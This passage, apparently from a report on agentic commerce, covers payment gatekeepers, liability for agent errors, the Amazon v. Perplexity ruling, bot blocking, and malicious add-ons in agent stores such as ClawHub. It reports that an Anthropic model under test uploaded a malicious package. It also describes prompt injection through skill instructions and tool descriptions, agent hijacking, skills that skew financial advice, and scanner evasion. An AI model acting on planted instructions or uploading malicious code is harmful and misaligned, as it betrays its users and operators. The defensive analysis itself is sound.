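The card networks are trying to join this market. When Visa launched its protocol, it said it was working with Coinbase to make the protocol compatible with x402. Mastercard has announced Agent Pay for Machines, designed for very large numbers of very small payments, according to American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*. If the networks succeed, some of these payments will come back under their rules, but x402 itself does not require agents to register with them.

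Several organisations could still block a stablecoin payment:

| Organisation | What it can do | How an agent might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Freeze the coins at an address | Move them first or use another coin |
| Wallet provider | Refuse to sign, or cap spending | Hold its own private key |
| Company that processes x402 payments | Refuse to process them | Use another processor |
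| Exchange | Refuse to convert coins to ordinary money | Pay sellers who keep the coins |
| Seller | Refuse the agent | Find another seller |

For stablecoin payments, the issuer is the closest equivalent to a card network. Circle and Tether, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, can freeze their coins at particular addresses, so they can stop payments in those coins even on a public blockchain. The GENIUS Act, a US law enacted in July 2025, requires the issuers it licenses to be able to freeze or block transfers when lawfully ordered to.

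But a stablecoin issuer has less control than a card issuer. Maya's bank approves or declines each card purchase before it happens, whereas a stablecoin issuer normally acts against an address after someone has connected it with a crime, and software can create a new address in a fraction of a second. The issuer also doesn't know what the agent bought, and it would freeze coins because of a court order or sanctions, not because an agent bought the wrong shoes. Stablecoin payments are also usually final, so Maya couldn't ask her bank to reverse one.

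Most suppliers, probably including Maya's shoe shop, still want ordinary money, as Denton argued. But if an agent can rent servers with stablecoins, the server company may be the best gatekeeper. It can see which customers use a lot of computing power and switch off their servers, however they paid.

### Who bears the loss

American law protects cardholders well against thieves, but it is less clear about agents that exceed their instructions. A credit card holder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, defined as use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. A cardholder who uses a shopping agent has given it some authority. Debit card rules are less generous, and a customer who willingly hands over a card or its details is generally responsible for what the recipient does with it until the customer tells the bank to stop it. Congress and regulators wrote these rules about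 people, and courts will have to decide how they apply to software.

Banks are setting their own rules on who is responsible for what agents do, without waiting for the courts. In November, Wells Fargo told its customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). American Express had taken nearly the opposite position in April, when it pledged to pay for errors by agents registered with it, Kubinec reports.

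The difference makes some sense because American Express issues many of its own cards and also runs the network they use. American Express's *The next generation of commerce* describes a system that allows only verified agents to make payments. If the company admits a bad agent, it pays for the mistake, so it has a reason to check agents carefully and expel those that cause losses. A card issuer such as Wells Fargo doesn't control Visa's registry and may have no contract with the agent's operator.

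Visa decides which agents to admit and earns fees when they spend, but it is neither Maya's bank nor the shop that sold her the shoes. If her agent makes a bad purchase, the loss will normally fall on her, her bank or the shop. Visa would suffer if people stopped trusting agents that use its cards, but that is a weaker incentive than paying for each error. Kraakman identified this problem, in which a gatekeeper lacks enough incentive of its own to prevent harm.

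Visa also presents its protocol as a way for shops to reduce chargebacks, the refunds that banks force on them after a dispute. Some of the chargebacks prevented would be dishonest claims. But a shop could use a valid signature to argue that Maya authorised the overpriced shoes, even though the agent had followed a stranger's hidden message. Unless the rules treat manipulation separately, better proof of the agent's identity could leave her worse off.

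The operator should usually pay in that case, because it chose the model, can test the agent against hidden messages, and can spread the cost over all its customers. Neither Maya nor her bank can do any of this. Visa could make operators accept this responsibility when they register and require a deposit or insurance from any that might be unable to pay. Maya should still bear the loss if she gave the wrong shoe size, and the shop should bear it if it sent the wrong pair.

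### The network that keeps the list

A card network also has commercial reasons to favour some agents. A shopping agent can compare ways to pay as well as products. If a shop offered $2 off for a bank transfer, the agent might take the discount, and Visa would earn nothing. People seldom bother to compare ways to pay, partly because they like their cards' rewards. In October, PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reported that Mastercard wanted agents to keep using the shopper's chosen card, along with its rewards. That would respect the shopper's preference, if they had one, but it would also protect Mastercard from agents that looked for a cheaper way to pay.

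Visa could put pressure on such an agent without expelling it, for example by taking longer to certify it or imposing stricter limits on its tokens. Nothing suggests that Visa has done this, but the concern is plausible because the US Justice Department sued Visa in September 2024, alleging that it kept competitors out of the debit card market. Visa denies the allegation.

In April 2026 Visa also launched Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single connection through which agents can pay and shops can accept their orders. Visa (2026) said that the service works with other networks and protocols. This would save a small shop from building several connections, but it also makes Visa a middleman for payments that use its competitors. EMARKETER's *Visa’s agentic commerce hub positions the network as an agentic middle man* highlights this role. If most agents came to depend on the hub, Visa could influence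 which of them reached shops, even for purchases not made with a Visa card. The consultant Richard Crone complained to American Banker that Visa was equipping AI companies before it equipped banks and retailers.

The technology allows organisations other than the card networks to run the registries. The signatures are based on Web Bot Auth, an open proposal for identifying automated visitors, and a shop can look up an agent's key in any directory it trusts. Lohe and Allen wrote that Visa and Mastercard would host their own directories "to start". An independent organisation could confirm who operates an agent and publish its key, while each network still decided which agents could use its cards. An agent that Visa refused could still identify itself to a shop and pay another way.

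## Amazon v. Perplexity: an agent that would not identify itself

An agent registry governs only the agents whose operators join it. Perplexity, an AI company best known for its search engine, refused even to identify its shopping agent to Amazon. Amazon sued, and in August 2026 an appeals court decided that Amazon would probably lose its claim that this broke anti-hacking law.

### An agent that uses the customer's own login

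The agent is part of Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which runs on the user's computer. Perplexity calls it the Assistant, and a user switches it on by clicking a tab in the corner of the window, as PPC Land explains. Suppose Maya has logged in to Amazon in Comet and asks the Assistant to buy a phone charger:

1. The Assistant captures the page on her screen, as a screenshot or a copy of its code, and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
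2. The servers work out the next step and send an instruction back to her computer, such as which charger to click on.
3. The Assistant carries out the instruction, and her browser requests the next page from Amazon.
4. Amazon sends the page to her browser, and the process repeats until the order is complete.

Amazon therefore receives every request from Maya's computer, at her home internet address, with the cookie that shows she has logged in. Her browser also sends a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser. Amazon wanted Perplexity to use this string to identify the Assistant, but Comet's string named Google Chrome instead.

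Comet is built on the same software as Chrome, and some other browsers that use this software also send Chrome's string so that websites work properly, which makes Comet's use of it less sinister. But Amazon couldn't tell from the string whether Maya or the Assistant had clicked. Even a truthful label would have been weak evidence, since any program can copy it or leave it out. The signed requests in Visa's and Mastercard's programmes prevent copying, but an agent can still send unsigned requests.

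A website can still look for unusual behaviour, such as clicks that come too quickly or always land in the exact centre of a button. But an agent's developer can change this behaviour once sites start to look for it, and some human customers will behave oddly too. If a shop had 10 million human visits a day and wrongly blocked 0.1% of them (invented figures), it would turn away 10,000 visits a day.

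### From a warning to a lawsuit

The companies had already argued about an earlier product. In November 2024 Perplexity was buying from Amazon for its customers through a few accounts it managed, which could make returns difficult. Amazon's lawyer wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) that Perplexity had agreed to stop doing this and not to use agents in the store without Amazon's consent.

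Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in early August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused. According to PPC Land's account of Amazon's complaint, a Perplexity executive claimed that Comet wasn't "agentic", although the company advertised it that way. On 19 August Amazon put up a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it.

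Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until the following Monday to comply. Amazon sued in early November, arguing that trespassing with code was as unlawful as trespassing with a lockpick. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported that Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal district court in San Francisco, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity's agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to destroy the data they had obtained there (eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). It never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, then suspended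 it during the appeal.

### Who "accesses" Amazon?

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 anti-hacking law that carries criminal penalties and also lets victims sue. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

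Chesney concentrated on authorisation. Maya can let the Assistant use her account, but in Chesney's view Perplexity also needed permission from Amazon, which had refused it. The Ninth Circuit asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing that "much of this case turns on the proper analogy", according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's servers.

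On 4 August the court rejected that analogy and vacated the injunction. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, sets out the court's reasoning. Accessing a computer means gaining entry to it, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They received screenshots from Maya's computer and sent back instructions, which didn't count as entry. The Assistant couldn't be the one that entered either, because the law is about access by a person, and the Assistant is a tool "however advanced it is". The person accessing Amazon's computers was therefore Maya, who has every right to use her own account.

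The court also distinguished its own decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which Kaba had cited in his letter. That decision went against a company that kept using Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The court reasoned that Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and that the earlier judges had merely assumed there was access. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that the court found more help in a case about a browser extension that collected data Meta had already sent to a user's computer.

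It also mattered that the CFAA is a criminal law, because judges normally read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour and must apply the same reading in civil cases. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its users might have committed a crime by helping. The claim under California's similar law failed for the same reason as the federal one.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found the argument that the Assistant might miss the best price weak and abstract, and were unconvinced by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

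I think the court was right not to expose ordinary shoppers to possible criminal liability, but its test depends on details that make little difference to the shop. If the same AI model bought the same charger through a browser running on Perplexity's servers, Perplexity might be the one accessing Amazon. Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects developers to respond with agents that run through users' own browsers and devices. Websites find those agents the hardest to recognise.

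### The claims that remain

The court wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It ruled only on how likely Amazon was to win, based on the evidence so far. It said that a more autonomous agent, or one with a direct connection to the site, could lead to a different result. It also left websites free to enforce their terms of service. Amazon could still bring claims such as breach of contract, interference with its customers' contracts, or trespass on its computer systems.

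These claims can succeed even when a CFAA claim fails. The data company hiQ won a CFAA ruling in the Ninth Circuit after LinkedIn tried to stop it from copying public profiles. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon's customers accept its conditions when they open an account, but Amazon is unlikely to want to sue them. To bring a contract claim against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had also accepted the conditions, perhaps through the accounts it managed in 2024, or that it had led customers to break them.

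On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026)). The court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court that relied more on contract law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers contact Amazon's directly, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis.

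### Security, advertising and the choice of tools

Amazon's security argument is stronger than its evidence of harm to shoppers. Kaba cited reports that attackers could hijack Comet's agent with a single malicious link, and that the agent would follow a phishing email to a fake bank site and ask the user for a password. He also objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in one agent, a label identifying that agent would let Amazon stop it without affecting anyone else.

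Unlabelled agents can also cause a kind of advertising fraud, even if nobody intends it. Sellers on Amazon typically pay each time someone clicks on their ad. If an agent opens 20 sponsored products to compare them, 20 sellers may pay for a visit by software. Amazon has to filter out such clicks or charge its advertisers for them, and it can't filter out clicks that look like Maya's. A click from an agent that is about to buy may be worth paying for, but the seller should know that it came from an agent.

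Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A closer comparison would be a friend whom a customer sends to the shop with a list, because the Assistant acts for a customer Amazon already serves, whereas a delivery app deals with the restaurant as a business.

Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools and to "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Civil liberties groups supported Perplexity for broader reasons, in briefs including the ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined. After the ruling, the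 Knight Institute said that computer crime laws shouldn't penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. It was also concerned for journalists and researchers who use automated tools to investigate online platforms, which could choose who investigates them if they could ban such tools.

Amazon has its own assistants to protect. In May 2026 it put Alexa for Shopping into its search bar, replacing an earlier chatbot, Rufus (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push*, 2026). Another assistant, "Buy for Me", completes purchases from other retailers inside Amazon's app (PYMNTS, *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*). Apple and Google have a similar conflict of interest over assistants on their phones. Amazon also earned $68 billion from advertising in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking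 Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026). Even a perfectly secure agent threatens that income if it goes straight to the cheapest charger.

Amazon's treatment of other companies' agents suggests a label wouldn't have been enough. In November 2025 it added two of OpenAI's bots to its robots.txt file, in which a website lists the automated visitors it doesn't want. Amazon could list them because they gave their names. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to exclude Amazon from the assistant. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details, while Meta said it kept those details where the agent couldn't see them.

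Amazon had asked Perplexity to identify its agent and to obey whatever Amazon then decided. Amazon's security and advertising arguments support the demand for identification much better than the demand for obedience. Perplexity had little reason to identify its agent while it expected the demand for obedience to follow. *Delegation Rights* suggested a ban on arbitrarily excluding certified agents, which would help to separate the two demands.

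### When an agent gains by identifying itself

After the Ninth Circuit's ruling, a site in the western United States can't count on anti-hacking law to make an agent like Comet's identify itself. A contract might do so, but the site first has to notice the agent, and enforcing the contract takes years. An admission scheme for such agents therefore depends mostly on what members gain and how well sites can block non-members.

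Let q be the chance that a site serves an agent that hides, and r the chance that it serves the same agent when it identifies itself. If access is all the developer cares about, identification pays only when

r > q.

If a shop blocks 40% of hidden agents and admits every registered one, a hidden agent's chance of getting in is q = 0.6 and a registered agent's is r = 1, so registering is the better choice. At Amazon, r is close to zero for an agent without the company's approval, so hiding is better even if Amazon catches nine in ten hidden agents. Better detection alone won't persuade developers to identify their agents to a site that refuses identified agents.

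Faster access is also a weak benefit for an agent like Comet's, which already gets in with its user's login. Benefits that a hidden agent can't obtain should work better, such as American Express's promise to pay for errors by agents registered with it, since an agent posing as its user can't qualify.

### Blocking many sites' visitors at once

Amazon can afford engineers to try to block each new version of Comet. A small shop can't, but it can buy protection from a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers sit between websites and their visitors. CDNs began as a way to deliver pages faster by keeping copies close to readers. Because every request reaches the CDN first, it can also refuse requests on the site's behalf. Cloudflare, one of the largest CDNs, serves about a fifth of all websites.

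The CDN compares each request with traffic it has seen on other sites. It checks the internet address, how the program sets up its encrypted connection, and whether the same visitor has behaved strangely elsewhere. It can often detect a simple script posing as Chrome because the script sets up the connection differently. The CDN then estimates how likely the visitor is to be automated and lets it in, tests it or refuses it, depending on the site's settings. Once the CDN can recognise a new agent, it can take only minutes to update the protection of every customer that blocks such agents.

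Cloudflare used this power against Perplexity in August 2025. The dispute concerned crawlers, which collect pages for an AI company to use, rather than Comet. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of sending disguised crawlers to sites that had barred its declared ones, removed the company from its list of verified bots, and gave its customers rules to block the disguised crawlers. Perplexity denied the accusation and said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. Whether or not Cloudflare was right, its finding affected Perplexity's access to many sites whose owners had never looked at the evidence.

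Comet's Assistant is harder to detect because it connects from a Chrome-like browser on a customer's computer. A CDN is more likely than a single shop to notice that thousands of customers have started clicking in the same way, but a person it wrongly classes as a bot may have trouble with many unrelated sites at once.

Unapproved agents that identify themselves truthfully may be affected most. Suppose a student writes an agent that checks theatre websites for cheap seats and labels it truthfully. If the CDN refuses unknown agents by default, the student has to apply to the CDN, persuade each theatre to make an exception, or change the label to "Chrome", which takes a minute. The CDN will always block the agent under its true label but might let it through under the false one.

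A better default would give unknown agents that sign their requests limited access, such as slow access to public pages, and widen it if nobody complains. As with Visa's registry, developers would need published rules and a way to appeal, since they can't realistically argue with thousands of site owners. This wouldn't help a journalist whose investigation depends on the platform not knowing about it, so some tools should be allowed to operate without identifying themselves.

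For the most serious risks, a shop may not need to know whether Maya or her agent is clicking. It could ask for her fingerprint before it sends an expensive order to a new address. Neither an agent in her browser nor a thief who has taken control of it can supply one. The extra step would annoy customers if the shop required it for small purchases, and it wouldn't prevent false ad clicks. To deal with those, Amazon would still have to detect the agent or persuade its developer to label it.

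## Stores for agent add-ons: ClawHub, connector directories and ChatGPT apps

Website operators may know which agent they are dealing with and who made it, but not what it will do, because many people extend their agents with add-ons written by strangers and found in public stores. One store, ClawHub, let almost anyone publish until early 2026, when researchers found hundreds of malicious add-ons there. It then had to build a review process while its catalogue grew more than twentyfold in four months.

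### Skills and connectors

A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, usually called SKILL.md, and often some scripts. The agent first reads only a short description of the skill. If a user's request seems to match, the agent loads the full instructions and follows them, which can include running the scripts.

A connector gives an agent access to a service, such as a calendar or a company database. Most connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. The connector's developer runs a server that sends the agent a list of tools, each described in ordinary language. The agent picks a tool and sends a request, and the server carries it out and returns the result. ChatGPT apps are connectors that can also show things like maps inside the chat.

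A sentence in a skill can do as much harm as a program, because the agent already has the access the program would need. Suppose Maya installs a skill for summarising meetings, and one line tells the agent to email a copy of every summary to a certain address. The skill contains no malicious code, and the agent sends the emails from Maya's account. The same line would be harmless if the address were her own archive. Connectors carry a similar risk, because agents may treat a tool's description as an instruction (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*).

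In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often such attacks work. They used AI to generate malicious skills, ran each one with a real coding agent in an isolated environment, and checked whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. The attacks succeeded in 94.5% of cases when the harm was in code, and in 75.8% when it was only in the text. The second figure is less certain because an AI model judged whether the text attacks had succeeded.

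### Malware on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public store for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, often with access to their email, files and messages. In early 2026, a publisher needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old to list an add-on, called a skill. ClawHub relied on users to report bad skills and automatically hid any skill that more than three of them had reported, so one person with four accounts could hide a rival's skill until a moderator noticed.

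The security company Koi carried out the first full audit, reported in *ClawHavoc* (2026). The researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help examine all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, and confirmed the findings himself. He found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign. Those skills were disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube summarisers and similar tools that needed another program to work. That program was malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. One of the other six skills was disguised as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outsider.

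Later counts gave very different shares. Snyk, another security company, confirmed by hand that 76 of 3,984 skills were malicious, but its *Technical Report* (2026) says the company did not have time to check everything its scanner had flagged. The antivirus company ESET produced the largest count, which covers several stores, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

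| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Snyk, early 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koc and colleagues, 31 May | 67,453 | 206 | 0.3% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | about 900,000 | over 3,000 | 0.3% |

Koi's count included many near-identical skills that had not yet been removed. The figure from Koc and colleagues is based on ClawHub's own automated verdicts after four months of removals. Koi, Snyk and ESET sell malware protection, so they gain from alarming numbers, but ClawHub did remove the skills from the early campaigns or mark them as malicious.

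### The checks ClawHub added

In February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus engines, would scan every skill on ClawHub. An AI model at VirusTotal would also analyse each skill in full and summarise what it did. ClawHub would approve skills the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, block malicious ones and rescan every skill daily. OpenClaw admitted that a harmful instruction in ordinary language wouldn't match any virus signature.

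ClawHub has since added two scanners, NVIDIA's SkillSpector and Tencent's A.I.G. ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, uses their findings in reaching a verdict. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name and description fit the access it requests and what it does. Wide access isn't a fault in itself, since a skill for publishing articles has to be able to publish. ClawHub also refuses a kind of compiled file that A.I.G can't inspect, which is a sensible rule for any store that relies on scanning.

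OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says that when ClawHub blocks a version, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the problems and submit a new version. Banned publishers can appeal. Both improve on the vague notice Apple sent the developer of an AI photo app.

ClawHub's rules also protect people other than its users. Koc and colleagues mention a browsing skill that was judged malicious because it advertised ways to get past websites' bot checks, though it might not have harmed its user. A store can therefore help sites like Amazon keep out agents that the sites struggle to recognise.

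### What still got through

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched ClawHub between February and May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the new checks hadn't blocked. Two delivered password-stealing malware using much the same false "prerequisite" as the skills Koi had found, and ClawHub had given one of them a "Pass". A third was disguised to get past the scanners. Another company had exposed that skill in March, but it was still available to download in mid-May.

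The last two used the agent itself to make money. One posed as a financial adviser and told the agent to recommend products through links that paid the publisher. It fetched the product list from the publisher's server each time, so the publisher could change the advice after review, much like bait-and-switch phone apps. The other had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to push up the price of a token that the skill's operator had bought cheaply. ClawHub deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The checks missed at least these five malicious skills, but the count doesn't show what share of all malicious skills they missed.

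ClawHub's scanners also rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues, who work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compared the results of VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a simpler scanner that looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. At least one of the three flagged 35,600 of the 67,453 skills, but all three flagged only 468. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub finally judged malicious, while SkillSpector had flagged 7%. The researchers say the results differ because VirusTotal mostly finds known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for instructions that give an agent too much power. This is a good reason to use several scanners, but an AI model, not people, made the final verdicts, so nobody knows how many were right.

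ClawHub labelled 37.8% of the skills "suspicious", including a TV remote control by one of OpenClaw's maintainers. Koc and colleagues say the label means "review before trusting" and isn't an accusation. But when more than a third of a store's skills carry a warning, many users will probably stop reading it. Google feared the same would happen with browser warnings about Symantec.

Other stores have similar trouble. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August that attackers had copied legitimate skills and added code to steal credentials later, and that one family of skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* describes a malicious copy that was still on skills.sh, another large store, after passing three security scans.

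### Stores with stricter admission

OpenAI, Anthropic and the MCP project run more selective lists of connectors. Their rules change often, so the table compares the rules they had published by early 2026 with ClawHub's later rules.

| Store | Checks before listing | Checks on updates | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT apps | Developer's identity, privacy policy, tool descriptions and a trial of the app | New review if the tools or their descriptions change | OpenAI can cut the app off for all users |
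| Anthropic's connector directory | Privacy policy, tool descriptions and a trial with a test account, but no security audit | Mostly left to the developer | Anthropic can delist the connector and refuse to connect to it |
| Official MCP registry | Control of a GitHub account or web domain | Same identity check for each new version | Registry marks the entry as deleted, but installed copies keep working |
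| ClawHub | Automated scans | Scans of each new version | ClawHub hides the skill, but installed copies keep working |

OpenAI locks the names and descriptions of an app's tools when it publishes the app. The developer then can't add new instructions for the agent to a description, but can still change what the server does or sends back. An app that returned accurate hotel prices during review could later return prices that favour one chain.

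The MCP registry works more like a certificate authority than an app store. It confirms that a publisher controls a name and lets the publisher list connectors only under that name. It stores a description of each connector and a link to it, but leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to other stores that copy its list. A dishonest developer with a real domain can therefore list a connector, just as a phisher can get a web certificate.

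OpenAI and Anthropic can remove an add-on most effectively, because requests to a remote connector normally pass through their servers. Neither can recover data the connector has already received. Their users can also add an unlisted connector by entering its address, so removing a connector from the directory bans it only if the company also blocks its address.

ClawHub can't reach a skill on someone's computer in this way. *Moderation and Account Safety* covers hidden listings and banned publishers, but not copies that users have already installed. Unit 42 found that some early malware kept running after the user deleted the skill that had installed it. Koi offers a free skill that checks installed skills against its list of malicious ones, but users have to know about it and distinguish it from the malicious skills Koi has found posing as security scanners. OpenClaw itself could check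 a list of banned skills each time it starts and refuse to load them.

### When applying costs almost nothing

Stores face a growing number of submissions, and attackers can keep trying with little effort. Guo and colleagues cite a rise in daily submissions on the main platforms from under 50 to over 500 within weeks. Many names on Koi's list repeat the same words with different random endings, such as two dozen versions of "wallet-tracker", which suggests that a script produced them. Snyk also saw attackers republish the same skill under new names and accounts.

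A few accounts published most of the malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the security company Antiy traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had 677. In a separate collection of 703 malicious skills from real attacks, Guo and colleagues found that two accounts had published 81%. With a simple limit of five skills per new account, ClawHub would have held the twelve accounts to at most 60 skills.

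Such a limit can matter more than a better scanner. Suppose a scanner catches 98.4% of malicious skills, and an attacker submits 50 that differ enough for the scanner to judge each one independently. The chance that at least one gets in is

1 − 0.984^50 ≈ 0.55.

If the store closes the account and removes all its skills as soon as the scanner catches one, those 50 attempts gain the attacker very little. The attacker would do better to submit one skill from each of 50 accounts. The store's protection then depends on how hard accounts are to get, and anyone can get a week-old GitHub account for free by waiting a week. A small fee or an identity check would make accounts harder to get, but it would also put off hobbyists, as Android developers complained.

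An identity check at the start also doesn't guarantee that the publisher stays the same. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found 121 skills on two stores that linked to seven abandoned GitHub projects. Anyone could have registered the old owners' account names and replaced the skills. The researchers reserved the names to prevent this and told the stores. ClawHub wasn't vulnerable in this way because it keeps its own copies of skills. But *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in June that publishers there used names that made them look like someone else.

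AI agents can submit add-ons to stores as well as use them. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that one of its models, while under test, had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A store may therefore receive an add-on that an agent submitted without its operator's knowledge. Checking the account owner's identity would still give the store someone to contact, but wouldn't show whether that person meant to publish anything. Agents could also write 50 different versions of a skill as easily as a script now makes 50 copies, and the different versions would be harder to link to one another.

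### Can AI reviewers keep up?

False alarms are a harder problem than speed in screening skills, because AI can read a skill faster than a person can. Guo and colleagues tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they generated, and 4,000 benign ones. The table applies three of their results to an imaginary store with 100,000 skills, of which one in 300 is malicious, roughly the share that ESET found.

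| Scanner | Malicious skills caught in the test | Benign skills flagged in the test | Imaginary store: caught, out of 333 | Imaginary store: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with AI | 98.4% | 23.4% | 328 | about 23,300 |
| A.I.G | 86.6% | 15.5% | 288 | about 15,400 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 72 | about 100 |

With the most sensitive scanner, only about one flagged skill in 70 would be malicious. The two AI scanners ran on small, cheap models, and the much stronger models now available may do better. But part of the problem would remain, because a skill may have a good reason to install a program or ask for a password. The reviewer has to decide whether the request fits the task, and people might disagree about that.

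VirusTotal caught 88% of the malicious skills that came from real attacks, despite its poor results in the table. Most of those skills delivered known malware, which antivirus engines are good at finding. A virus scan would therefore have stopped most of the early attackers with hardly any false alarms. It would work less well once attackers adapted, for example by writing the attack into a skill's instructions. A.I.G, which ClawHub now uses, caught 99.2% of attacks that relied on code but 74.8% of those that relied on text. It caught only 35.8% of skills that slant an agent's answers, as the false financial adviser did.

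People can still check the flagged skills if there aren't too many. At 500 submissions a day, the most sensitive scanner would raise about 117 false alarms. If each took ten minutes to check (a figure assumed for illustration), two or three full-time reviewers could handle them. OpenAI or Anthropic could afford that, but a volunteer project would find it hard. Ten times as many submissions would require about 25 reviewers.

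A second automated check could reduce the number of flagged skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found in March that ClawHub's two scanners failed 36% and 42% of the skills they had checked. The researchers then took flagged skills from other sources and examined the rest of the GitHub project each one came from. If a skill asks for access to a database and belongs to an established database project, for example, the request is probably legitimate. After this check, which cost about one cent per case, only 15 of 2,887 flagged cases still looked suspicious. Two researchers also examined 18 of the projects by hand and judged them all benign.

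This shows that most of the alarms were probably false, but not that the second check would still flag the harmful skills. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a convincing project around a harmful skill. AI makes that easier too, so the check may become less reliable as more stores use it.

Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes another way to choose which skills people should review. It used AI and ordinary code analysis to compare what 49,943 OpenClaw skills declared with what they did, and found differences in 80% of them, mostly because of careless documentation. Unit 42 marked only 2,490 skills, or 5%, for mandatory review because these combined several steps into a possible attack, such as reading a password and then sending it somewhere. At ten minutes each, one person could review them in about ten weeks. If one skill in 300 is malicious, more than nine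 in ten of the marked skills would be false alarms.

Stores could also run each new skill in an isolated environment and watch what the agent does, as Guo and colleagues did with thousands of generated skills. Koc and colleagues expect this method to be the most accurate, but expensive for a whole store. A store could first test skills that ask for passwords or permission to run programs, and admit the rest without the test but with less access. A skill that waits a week before misbehaving would still pass, so the agent should also ask its user before sending a password or money to an address it hasn't used before.
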